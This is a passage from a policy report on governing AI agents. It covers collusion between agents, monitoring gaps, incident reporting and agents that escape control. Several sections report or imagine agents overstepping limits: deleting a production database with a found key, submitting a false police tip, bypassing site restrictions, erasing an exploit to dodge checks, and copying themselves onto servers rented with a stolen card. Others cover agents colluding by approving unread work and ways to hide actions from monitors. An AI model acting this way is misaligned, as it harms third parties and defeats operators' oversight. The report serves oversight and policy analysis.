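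Some of these cases are probably closer to parallel behaviour than to collusion. The rule was impossible to satisfy, the approvals were usually right, and a sensible employee might have done the same. Some pairs made an explicit agreement in their messages, which fits the definition of collusion well, but in others one agent loosened the rule privately. Agents also kept accepting unread work from a new partner that never returned the favour, which looks more like a bad habit than an agreement. Whether or not the agents colluded, the operator has lost its check, and it should first look at whether the checking agent can get what it needs to do the job.

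The experiments cast doubt on the six agencies' advice to require agreement among several agents, as well as a person's approval, for high-stakes actions. Agreement may mean very little when the agents have worked together for months, and it may mean little even when they have never been in contact. Reid and colleagues cite a study which found that when two models both get an answer wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the agents' agreement means little, the person's approval is the only real check.

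OpenAI's response to its agents' message board addresses a different weakness. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that the company plans training environments that teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. This should help against message boards, but it would not have helped in the checking game, where the agents used the channel their operator had given them. It also relies on the model behaving as trained, so it does not reach the controlled level.

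### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

The fullest treatment of risks between agents in an official publication is a report by Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute. The Australian industry department funded the report and published it on 10 August 2026. It sorts uses of agents into three tiers according to how much authority anyone has over all the agents involved.

| Tier | Who is in charge | Some of the risks | Who can act |
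|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | Misunderstandings, errors that spread, false agreement | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules, for example in an online marketplace | Deceptive bargaining, overuse of shared resources, collusion | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
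| Open environments | Nobody | Fake identities, infection through shared tools, agents that gain control of reputation systems | Mostly nobody, until shared infrastructure exists |

A company can move to a lower row of the table without noticing. For example, a hotel might build an agent to deal with human suppliers. If a laundry then starts using an agent to reply, the hotel no longer controls every agent in the system.

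Reid and colleagues recommend controls on collusion for both companies and marketplaces. A company can make its agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text, which leaves less room for side agreements, and can review their messages and reasoning. A marketplace can watch all its sellers for prices that move together and suspend the agents responsible. It also has to require companies to use their own controls, because they profit from the collusion and have little reason to look for it. A marketplace that adopted all these measures would have a test, a control and a trigger for collusion.

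Tran and Yu's results suggest that these alarms would be unreliable. Prices move together even when each seller is only maximising its current profit, so a marketplace that suspended agents for matching price rises would suspend some that aren't colluding. The agents' written reasoning can mislead too, since many of them write about price wars they never wage. A marketplace would do better to treat such signals as a reason to investigate, perhaps by testing copies of the agents with a forced price cut. Agents might also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text or actions, which would make monitoring harder.

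In open environments, the proposals depend on things that do not exist yet, especially a trusted way to tell who is behind an agent. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. In a market with a similar ratio of agents to owners, one owner could pose as dozens of independent sellers.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that they make no policy recommendations, leave competition law and other legal questions to lawyers and regulators, and do not analyse dealings between two consumers' personal agents. The report also does not commit the Australian government to any course of action. A less obvious limitation is that they introduce collusion only at the second tier, among organisations with different interests, even though the agents in the checking game could all have belonged to one company.

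### What the guidance covers

Practice 1.2 of the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the most direct official provision on collusion. It advises organisations, where possible, to "limit communication between SI agents to intended channels to prevent unauthorized coordination". Like practice 1.4 on unauthorised copies, it counts as a control. A company that had followed it strictly would not have given OpenAI's agents a shared store where they could leave notes.

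But the agents in the checking game colluded through their intended channel because it was too narrow. An operator that responded to practice 1.2 by shortening messages could make that kind of collusion more likely. The practice does not address whether each agent can still receive the evidence it has to check, so operators should also consider this.

The definition of a control incident also leaves out pricing. An agent that approves work without reading it has broken its operator's explicit policy, so this could qualify if it was significant enough. The lamp shops' agents have not broken either shop's policies, so their pricing is not a control incident, even though it costs buyers $4,000 a week.

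The EU Code of Practice lists "colluding" with other AI models or systems among the tendencies that signatories have to consider as possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory that thinks collusion could contribute to a loss of control should therefore assess it. The signatory might test several copies of its own model together, but it is much less likely to test its model with competitors' models. Collusion that only raises the price of a product such as a lamp is not a systemic risk, so the Code does not require signatories to assess it.

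Singapore's framework warns that agents working together may coordinate in unintended ways, and it advises deployers to test them together as well as separately. Reid and colleagues also credit the framework with a useful technique, taint tracing, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label attached as agents pass the data on. The label would show where an agent got a competitor's price, for example, but would not stop the agent from using it.

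The Berkeley profile deals with harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent and change form on the way, like a computer virus. It recommends that agents trust no other agent by default and verify every request for access. This protects well against an agent that tries to trick or infect another, but two agents can pass every identity check and still collude if both gain from it.

| Provision | Agents of one operator | Agents of different organisations that exchange messages | Pricing agents that exchange no messages |
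|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices, 1.2 | Named, controlled outside the intended channels | Controlled only at the operator's own end | – |
| EU Code | Named, and assessed if the signatory finds it relevant | Named | – |
| Singapore framework | Named, assessed | Named | – |
| Berkeley profile | Named as a risk between agents, controlled for access | Controlled for access | – |
| Competition law | – | Enforced, if there is an agreement | Enforced only in special cases |

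### Competition law and the missing agreement

Competition law is the only entry in the table backed by courts and penalties, and it was written for people. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and "concerted practices", a looser term that still requires some form of contact or mutual understanding. Under both laws, a company may watch its competitors' prices and adapt to them on its own, as neighbouring petrol stations do every day.

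The lamp shops would therefore probably win in court. Neither owner contacted the other, and neither agent sent a message. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", sometimes without showing an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court refused to let the Commission use that power against parallel pricing without evidence of collusion or some other oppressive conduct.

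If the agents had exchanged messages and settled on $15, the case against the shops would be much stronger. Companies are generally responsible when their employees fix prices, and a court might well treat an agent's messages the same way. A shop could reply that it neither authorised nor knew about the deal, but courts have not yet settled how much that defence would protect it.

Some US states have started to legislate on pricing software. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. The term covers any technology that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. If both lamp shops rented the same pricing agent, that agent might well qualify. But a plaintiff who cannot show coercion still has to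 show an agreement. California made such claims somewhat easier to pursue by lowering the standard they must meet at the first stage in court.

New York went further, but only for housing. Since December 2025, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of software that combines several landlords' data can break the law without ever contacting another landlord. This removes the need to establish the hardest thing to prove. But the law depends on landlords' data being combined in a shared product. Two agents that each read the other shop's public website share no such product, so a similar law would miss them even if it covered the goods the shops sell.

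A legislature could drop the need for an agreement and prohibit prices above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that regulators cannot see into executives' minds either, and judge them by their conduct. But high prices have many innocent causes, and a seller cannot easily obey a law that forbids it to notice its competitor's prices. Investigators can test software in a way that they cannot test executives. With saved copies of both agents, they could force one to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates, as Tran and Yu did. A law could require companies to keep such copies, though retaliation by itself would not prove an agreement under current law.

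### When nobody sees the whole exchange

Suppose two rival laundries use the same delivery firm, and all three companies use AI agents. While booking a van, the first laundry's agent mentions that the laundry will keep its price at €1,740 through the summer. The delivery firm's agent passes this on to the second laundry's agent, because the price affects how many vans the laundries will need. The second laundry's agent then raises its quote from €1,500 to €1,730. Over the next few months, the laundries' agents come to rely on these messages and stop undercutting each other.

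Each company has part of the record. The first laundry's log contains a routine message about vans. The delivery firm can read the messages on both sides but has no reason to look at laundry prices. The second laundry can see that its agent received information and later changed a quote, while the hotel sees two similar quotes. The three agents may run on models from three developers, and each developer receives separate requests that it may not be able to connect.

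According to Reid and colleagues, putting the record together would require each company to sign the log of its own agents' actions, a common identity system to link every agent to its owner, and a way to combine the logs into one history that nobody could secretly alter. A marketplace could impose these requirements on its members, but the laundries and the delivery firm deal with each other directly, so none of them can impose the requirements on the others. The provisions in the table do not impose them.

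Sharing the logs, even to look for collusion, could also reveal competitors' prices and plans to each other, which competition authorities do not want. An independent body would have to hold the records, and it would need funding.

Testing has the same limitation, because each company can test its own agent, but the agent's behaviour depends on which other agents it interacts with. In Cahyono's experiment, the speed at which collusion returned varied with the newcomer's model, and in the pricing experiments, a different kind of algorithm was enough to prevent collusion. A laundry that tested its agent against copies of that agent would learn little about how it would behave with other companies' agents.

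A competition authority could demand the logs from all three companies, if they had kept them. But it would first need a reason to suspect collusion, and the hotel, which is paying the higher price, has only the two quotes as evidence.

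## Tool use that nobody monitors

In the delivery-van case, three companies each held part of the record. Monitoring can also fail when there is only one company and one agent. Suppose the hotel's agent orders Monday's laundry collection twice. The hotel could miss the mistake in four ways, which need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | In the hotel's case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No record exists | The agent placed the second order through a program it wrote, and the log shows only that a program ran | Recording at a point that every action has to pass through |
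| Nobody reads the record | The log shows both orders, but the accountant opens it at the end of the month | Quicker review, by a person or by software |
| Someone dismisses the alert | Software flags the duplicate, but the manager has seen thirty false alarms that week and closes it | Fewer false alarms, and a second opinion before anyone closes a serious one |
| A third party has the record | The laundry's website shows both orders, while the hotel sees one combined charge on its card | A right to see the record quickly |

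Better logging software would help only with a missing record. A hotel with perfect logs could still have the other three problems.

### Actions that leave no record

Agents sometimes act through programs that the scaffolding cannot inspect, and sometimes they also remove evidence of what they did. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, describes a case from METR's research in which an agent designed an exploit to erase itself after running, to avoid checks for altered files. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators or both. These are collected cases, so they do not show how often agents behave this way, but they are a good reason to keep logs where agents cannot edit them.

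A more ordinary gap arises when an employee uses their own agent at work. Suppose the hotel's receptionist pays for a personal AI subscription and lets an agent in the browser answer guests' emails, which makes the receptionist an operator. The agent uses the receptionist's passwords, so the booking system shows the receptionist logging in from the usual desk. The hotel did not choose the agent, limit its permissions or ask for its logs, but it will have to deal with the guests if the agent cancels the wrong booking.

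The trusted register in the six agencies' April guidance works only for agents that identify themselves, and the booking system cannot distinguish the receptionist's agent from the receptionist. The hotel could block unapproved AI services on its network, but the receptionist could switch to a phone. Giving staff an approved agent that does the job well might work better, because they would have less reason to use their own.

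### Records that nobody read in time

On 18 July 2026 an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the agent to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the agent's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

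Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because the police website had flagged it as spam, and a person vets every tip before investigators follow it up. A smaller organisation might have acted on it.

The case also shows how hard it can be to recognise a harmful action. Each step was an ordinary use of a web page, so a monitor looking for hacking would have had no reason to flag it. It is unclear whether this was a control incident under the October definition, because Anthropic had told the agent to invent tasks and perform them, although nobody had told it to invent evidence.

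Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, puts such cases into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the agent's tool for fetching web pages.

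Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That assessment seems fair for the police tip, but outsiders cannot easily check the other cases because Anthropic, partly at the organisations' request, withheld their names and some details.

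The link-shortening cases matter for monitoring as well as access because a shortened link hides its destination. A log that contained only the link would not show which page the agent had opened.

Anthropic had also taken months to find a more serious incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic had not known to check these transcripts until it noticed them in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

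### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Faster reading would not have helped PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account of what happened on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web domains, but Railway did not limit keys to particular jobs, so the same key could be used to delete data. The agent sent one command, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the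 command had deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their schedules from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had the exact command and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a record existed and somebody had read it promptly. But Railway held the most important information, whether the data still existed anywhere, and more than 30 hours later it still could not answer. It eventually restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

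This account comes from an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers and who blames Cursor and Railway more than PocketOS, which had left a powerful key in a file its agent could read. The agent's "confession" is also weaker evidence than the title suggests. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its rules, but a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it describes what caused the action. The case does show that the agent ran a destructive command despite written instructions not to.

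### How much there is to read

After its July incident, Britain's AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from 122 runs. Assuming each message takes 30 seconds to read, one person would need about 1,770 hours, or 44 working weeks, to read them all, and nearly two working days for an average run. A message full of code could take much longer.

AI systems therefore do most of the reading, as METR's president told Congress, and they can handle the volume. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading them at 30 seconds each would need about 38 years of full-time work. The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, since Johnson reports that many researchers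 at the leading companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. But the search covered only one company, and the reviewer was an AI model from the same family as the models it reviewed.

The harder problem is that harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. The expected numbers of alerts are:

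real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them real. At five minutes each, checking them would take 84 hours, or the full working day of ten or eleven people. An employee who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. In June, staff let OpenAI's test continue after a correct alert, a judgment that would nearly always be right in a system like this one.

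| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% |

Fewer false alarms help staff far more than a better detection rate. If the monitor caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, staff would see only one more real alert among the thousand.

A company could add a second monitor to check the alerts from the first. If it kept 90% of the real ones and threw out 99% of the false ones, staff would see about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real. Staff could manage that number, but the company would miss one more action a day. But the calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. The same message might fool both monitors if they are built on the same model, and the studies of agents that check each other's work give reason to expect this.

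Monitoring also has to cover the action. In October METR published results from a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the system covered only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If harmful actions were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of those it covered would catch only seven or eight in ten of all harmful actions. It would catch fewer if agents could choose to act outside its coverage, and METR found ways they might. One exploit could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked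 the fixes.

OpenAI gave METR unusual access for this test, so the figures do not show that OpenAI's monitoring is worse than other companies'. Few companies that use agents could say what share of their agents' actions they monitor.

### What the documents require

For this risk, a measure counts as controlled if it produces a record or holds an action until someone checks it, even if the agent does not cooperate. The table covers the main provisions on logging, monitoring, agent identity and human approval.

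| Provision | Levels reached | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US key practices: a monitored gateway for network traffic, protection for the monitors, tests of controls by people and AI | Named, assessed, controlled | How many actions to review, and how soon |
| Six agencies' guidance: a trusted register of agents | Controlled | Agents that use a person's login |
| Six agencies' guidance: automatic cuts to permissions, human approval for high-stakes actions | Controlled; triggered once the organisation defines the trigger | Which behaviour is unexpected and which actions are high-stakes |
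| Singapore framework: monitoring after launch, an identity for each agent, human approval at significant checkpoints | Named, controlled | Which checkpoints, and whether the approver reads the request |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses: automatic logs, monitoring by the deployer, human oversight | Named, controlled, enforced once the duties apply | Every use that is not on the high-risk list |

The October practices are the strongest on monitoring. According to Johnson, they recommend outside monitoring tools to check that models do not use tools or privileges they should not have. A gateway on a separate machine records traffic without relying on the agent's cooperation. But it would not record what happens inside the agent's own computer, and it might show only that an encrypted message went to an approved website.

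Only the AI Act's provisions in the table have legal force. A provider must build a high-risk system so that it records events automatically, and a deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone them to December 2027. They would cover an agent that sorts job applications for the hotel, but not the hotel's purchasing agent.

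Even for high-risk uses, oversight rarely means that a person approves each action. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, however, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So legislators can write a precise rule about human review when they are worried enough about a particular mistake.

None of the provisions in the table specifies what share of actions must be reviewed, what detection rate a monitor must reach in tests, or how soon after an action the review must happen. The EU's six-month period applies to keeping logs, and a deployer could comply without reading most of them. Incident-reporting deadlines do not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed, because they start when a company learns of it. Anthropic told the police about the Philadelphia tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day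 deadline of this kind, and the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted.

Some existing practices come closer to such numbers. The October practices advise companies to test their controls before using them but set no pass mark, and METR's pilot shows that outsiders can measure how much a monitor sees. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a maximum delay, but only after an alert. The card industry's security standard requires businesses that handle card details to review certain security logs every day, which they can do with software. A daily review of an agent's payments would be a similar burden for a hotel, and it would have caught the duplicate laundry order before the second van arrived.

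### Which actions to review

A rule that simply required companies to review 1% of actions would do little. For the company with a million actions a day, reading a random 1% sample would take 83 hours at 30 seconds per action, and the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including any of the ten harmful actions.

Choosing which actions to review by their consequences makes more sense. In Anthropic's earlier sample of customers' tool calls, 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. At that rate the company would have 8,000 such actions a day, which would take 67 hours to review, less than the random sample. The review would also be much more likely to include a deleted database. It could still miss the Philadelphia tip, since a classifier might not treat filling in a form as irreversible. For a hotel with three agent payments a day, the review would take a couple of minutes.

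Cost is therefore a good reason not to have people read everything, but a poor reason to skip reviewing the few actions that matter most. The companies with the most actions to review are also best able to build software for the job.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log of the hotel agent's activity would contain guests' names, their dietary and medical requests, messages from staff and perhaps passwords. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A large store of such logs would also be a good target for thieves, including other agents looking for credentials. Some business customers have legitimate reasons to pay for agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, but those agreements also remove one place where someone could later look for evidence.

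The hotel could keep a short record of each action, with the tool, time, amount and recipient, for much longer than the full text. The short record would be enough to spot a duplicate order, but not to find out whether a hidden line on a web page had caused it. Any fixed period for keeping the full text will also be too short for some cases. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August, when a company that kept logs for only six months might already have deleted them.

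### Are access limits a better remedy?

Many security specialists would rather restrict what an agent can do than monitor it, because nobody has to detect an action that the agent cannot take. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that the agents in AISI's test did not need to escape from their sandbox. The environment worked as AISI had designed it, but the agents could do more than they were authorized to do.

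The companies and institutions involved seem to have reached a similar view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the unintended actions on real websites. Crane wants hosting companies to limit each key to particular operations and to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. Either change would have saved PocketOS's database, which was lost in nine seconds, too fast for a human reviewer to step in.

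Railway, however, owned the system that the agent acted on. It was not the agent's developer, deployer or operator, and most guidance on agents says little about what a company in that position should do. PocketOS could have kept the key out of the agent's reach, but only Railway could have limited what the key could be used to do.

The opposing view is that restrictions depend on knowing what agents do. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. OpenAI's experience with its software store supports this argument. The company's agents had permission to use the store, and nobody had thought of it as a place to leave messages or a route to the internet. An access limit blocks only what somebody has anticipated, so a company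 needs monitoring to find out which limits are missing.

An agent also needs some access to do its job. A purchasing agent has to be able to make payments, and it could make any of them wrongly. Access limits should come first for actions that are fast, irreversible and unnecessary for the task, as in the PocketOS case and probably the Philadelphia form case. Monitoring matters more for actions the agent must be allowed to take to do its job, such as the office-supplies agent's $90 purchases.

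The two methods can also work together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay that makes ordinary monitoring useless against a nine-second deletion. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one ends a task that may have been harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company with a million actions a day would lose up to a thousand legitimate tasks daily. Its managers would be under pressure to make the classifier less sensitive, and they could not use the table to decide how far to go.

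## Agents that no operator controls and the people they harm

An operator can block an agent's tool calls or end its task only while the operator still runs the software around the agent. Most guidance on agents assumes that the operator does. It also tends to assume that anyone harmed by an agent can find out whose agent it was.

Both assumptions can be wrong. An operator has lost control of an agent when it keeps running and the operator can no longer stop it or change its instructions. The operator may know this, or may believe the agent is still on its usual server. A victim may know that something broke into its computers but not whether it was a person or an agent, or which company started the agent. Hugging Face was in that position for several days in July.

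The October definition of a control incident covers an agent's escape but fits less well afterwards, since a copy on a rented server has no operator to set limits. The sensible reading is that the previous operator's limits still apply, because otherwise an agent could end an incident by escaping.

### A weekend on three rented servers

Suppose the hotel is in Vienna and its supplier built the purchasing agent on an open-weight model. The agent has to arrange Monday's laundry collection, but the supplier's server keeps crashing. The hours below are counted from 2 a.m. on Saturday.

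| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent finds a teacher's card details in a public file of stolen data. It rents servers in Germany, the United States and Singapore and starts a copy of itself on each |
| 3 | The copy in Germany breaks into a laundry's booking system and deletes 30 customers' orders to free a van |
| 5 | The copy finds a better slot at another laundry and books that instead |
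| 9 | The first laundry's owner discovers that the orders have gone |
| 12 | The laundry's IT contractor traces the connection to a German hosting company and complains |
| 20 | The hosting company suspends the server |
| 21 | The other two copies lose contact with the third and rent two more servers |
| 54 | The second laundry collects the hotel's linen on time |
| Day 12 | The teacher disputes the charges, and the hosting companies close the remaining accounts |

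Nobody planned an attack, and the agent did its job from the hotel's point of view. The card company eventually stops the copies without knowing they exist, unless the copies have already found another card.

At most steps, somebody could act well before anybody has to:

| Step | Who has the power | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The laundry, the hosting companies, the card company | Nobody has to look for escaped agents |
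| Attribute | Police, using the hosting companies' records; the supplier, if it checks its own | Nobody, unless the police open an investigation |
| Notify | Anyone who knows | The laundry, if its customers' personal data is at risk; the hotel, if it learns that guests' data left with the agent |
| Order a shutdown | Each hosting company for its own servers; courts and police within their own country | A hosting company that receives a valid order |
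| Preserve evidence | The hosting companies | A hosting company that receives a valid order |
| Compensate | Courts, insurers, the card company | Whoever a court finds liable; an insurer, if the policy covers the loss |

### Finding the agent and its owner

The laundry can start defending itself without knowing what attacked it. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that CISA's advice on attacks by people using AI agents is largely familiar, because many long-standing security practices still matter. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports similar findings from a debrief on an attack in which an agent issued about 20,000 commands. The defenders mostly followed the standard playbook, but faster and on a larger scale than most teams have practised.

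The speed of these attacks is a problem for small businesses. SANS estimates that AI gains higher privileges and moves between machines about 47 times as fast as the human benchmark, so eight hours of a human attacker's work would take about ten minutes. SANS sells training and has an interest in alarming its customers, but even a much smaller multiple would be too fast for a contractor who answers the phone on Saturday afternoon. Large companies are also better placed to learn from one another. *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Hugging Face briefed 650 corporate security chiefs after its break-in, but a small business such as a laundry has no security chief to send to a briefing.

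Identifying who is responsible for an attack is harder than defending against it. At hour 12, the hosting company's records name the teacher, who is another victim. Guidance for service providers from September 2026, summarised by ExecutiveGov, recommends coordinating with government or law enforcement before saying who was responsible. Following that advice here would spare the teacher a public accusation.

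The answer is in the hotel's instructions, which are stored in the copy's memory on the rented server. The hosting company could probably read the instructions in minutes, but privacy law and its own contracts limit when it may look through a customer's files. The police can demand the files if they open an investigation, but they might decide that thirty deleted laundry orders don't justify one.

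A government body might also connect several small cases that no police force would pursue separately. In November 2026 CISA changed its incident form, partly to help analysts spot possible links between attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). This could work well against copies of one agent if victims fill in the form. A bill that Johnson mentions would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI, but Congress has not passed it.

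### Who has to tell whom

The reporting stage of the October guidance, practices 8 to 10, covers affected parties, the government and the public. To prepare for it, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to rehearse their reporting and to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to the company.

This suits a developer that knows which company its agent has broken into, as OpenAI did from 20 July. In the Vienna case, the supplier is a deployer, and the practices only "may" apply to deployers. The supplier also does not know that it has anything to report. An incoming channel could solve that problem, but the laundry would have to guess whose channel to use, and might write to a dozen AI companies. Even the right developer could not help much, because it published the model's weights and has no record of who runs them.

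A single public address, run by a government body that forwards reports to the likely companies, would spare victims from having to guess which company to contact. NIST's May workshop covered a closely related subject. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formal reports to a designated authority. But an ordinary business with a broken booking system needs someone to tell it what happened, which is different from both.

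Binding law gives the laundry, which is the victim, more duties than it gives the supplier. Under EU data protection law, the laundry must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach of customers' personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put those people at risk. Its deadline is hour 81, or 11 a.m. on Tuesday, and is the only one certain to be running that weekend. The hotel would have a similar duty if the agent's memory contained guests' details, but its 72 hours would start only when it found out about the breach.

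A newer EU rule generally doesn't cover a supplier that only provides its agent as an online service. Since 11 September 2026, the rule has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. SaltyCloud (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report and 14 days for a final one.

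A US law known as CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Exterro's *Data Privacy Alerts*. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Some utilities that the law will cover can already have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026).

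### Shutting down the copies without losing the evidence

A hosting company can suspend a server in minutes under its terms of service, without a court order. But it can do this only on its own machines, and a German company hosting one copy of an agent has no reason to suspect that other copies are running in Singapore and the United States.

Nobody has clear authority over all the servers. Courts and police can act within their own countries and ask other countries for help, which often takes months. The supplier could not lawfully break into the rented servers to delete its own agent, because somebody else owns them.

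In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with court approval, had deleted malicious software called PlugX from more than 4,200 computers in the United States, as part of an international operation led by French authorities. So the legal tools for such an operation exist, at least between countries that cooperate. But the operation took months, and an autonomous agent might rent new servers to replace those it lost, which PlugX did not do.

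A quick shutdown can also destroy evidence. The copy's working memory is lost when the server stops, and some hosting companies delete a closed account's disks within days. This data might be the only record of why the agent copied itself. The best course is to disconnect the server from the network, then save its memory and disks before switching it off. That takes more skill and time than clicking "suspend", and a company that thinks it is handling ordinary card fraud has little reason to do it.

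The law can require a hosting company to preserve data it already holds. American providers must preserve records for 90 days if US authorities ask. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare to request it. Austrian prosecutors could therefore send an order directly to the German company, though they would probably not have heard of the case by hour 20. Preserving data in Singapore would require a separate request.

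### When an attacker starts it and the agent goes further

Suppose instead that the weekend began with the agent reading a laundry's web page that contained a hidden instruction to send a €1,740 deposit to a thief. The agent paid, and the bank blocked the hotel's card. The agent then found the teacher's card details, rented the three servers and carried on as before. The thief wanted one payment and knew nothing about what happened afterwards.

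Under the agencies' definition, the payment is not a control incident, because the thief directed it. The copying is less clear. Under a footnote in the guidance, actions "resulting from" a prompt injection count as instructed. If that phrase covers everything that would not have happened without the hidden line, nothing the agent did that weekend was a control incident. But the definition depends on whether anyone directed the agent to take "the action", which suggests judging each action separately. Nobody directed the copying, so on that reading it would be a control incident.

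The second reading is better. Under the first, a company could leave an escape out of its records if it found an injected instruction near the start. The footnote also allows the second reading, because it says only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, and an event can have later causes.

Some cases would be hard to decide on either reading. If the hidden line had read "keep trying from other machines if anything blocks you", the thief would arguably have directed the copying too, but probably not the break-in at the laundry. Investigators would have to decide how much of an agent's improvisation a vague instruction covers. Courts face similar questions when a hired criminal does more than the job required, and do not always agree.

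NIST's plans could split a mixed case between two sets of instructions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, with a separate stream of work for each. The supplier would need both sets of instructions before it knew the cause, so NIST's guidance should let a company begin containing an incident before classifying it.

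### Gruetzemacher's framework for loss of control

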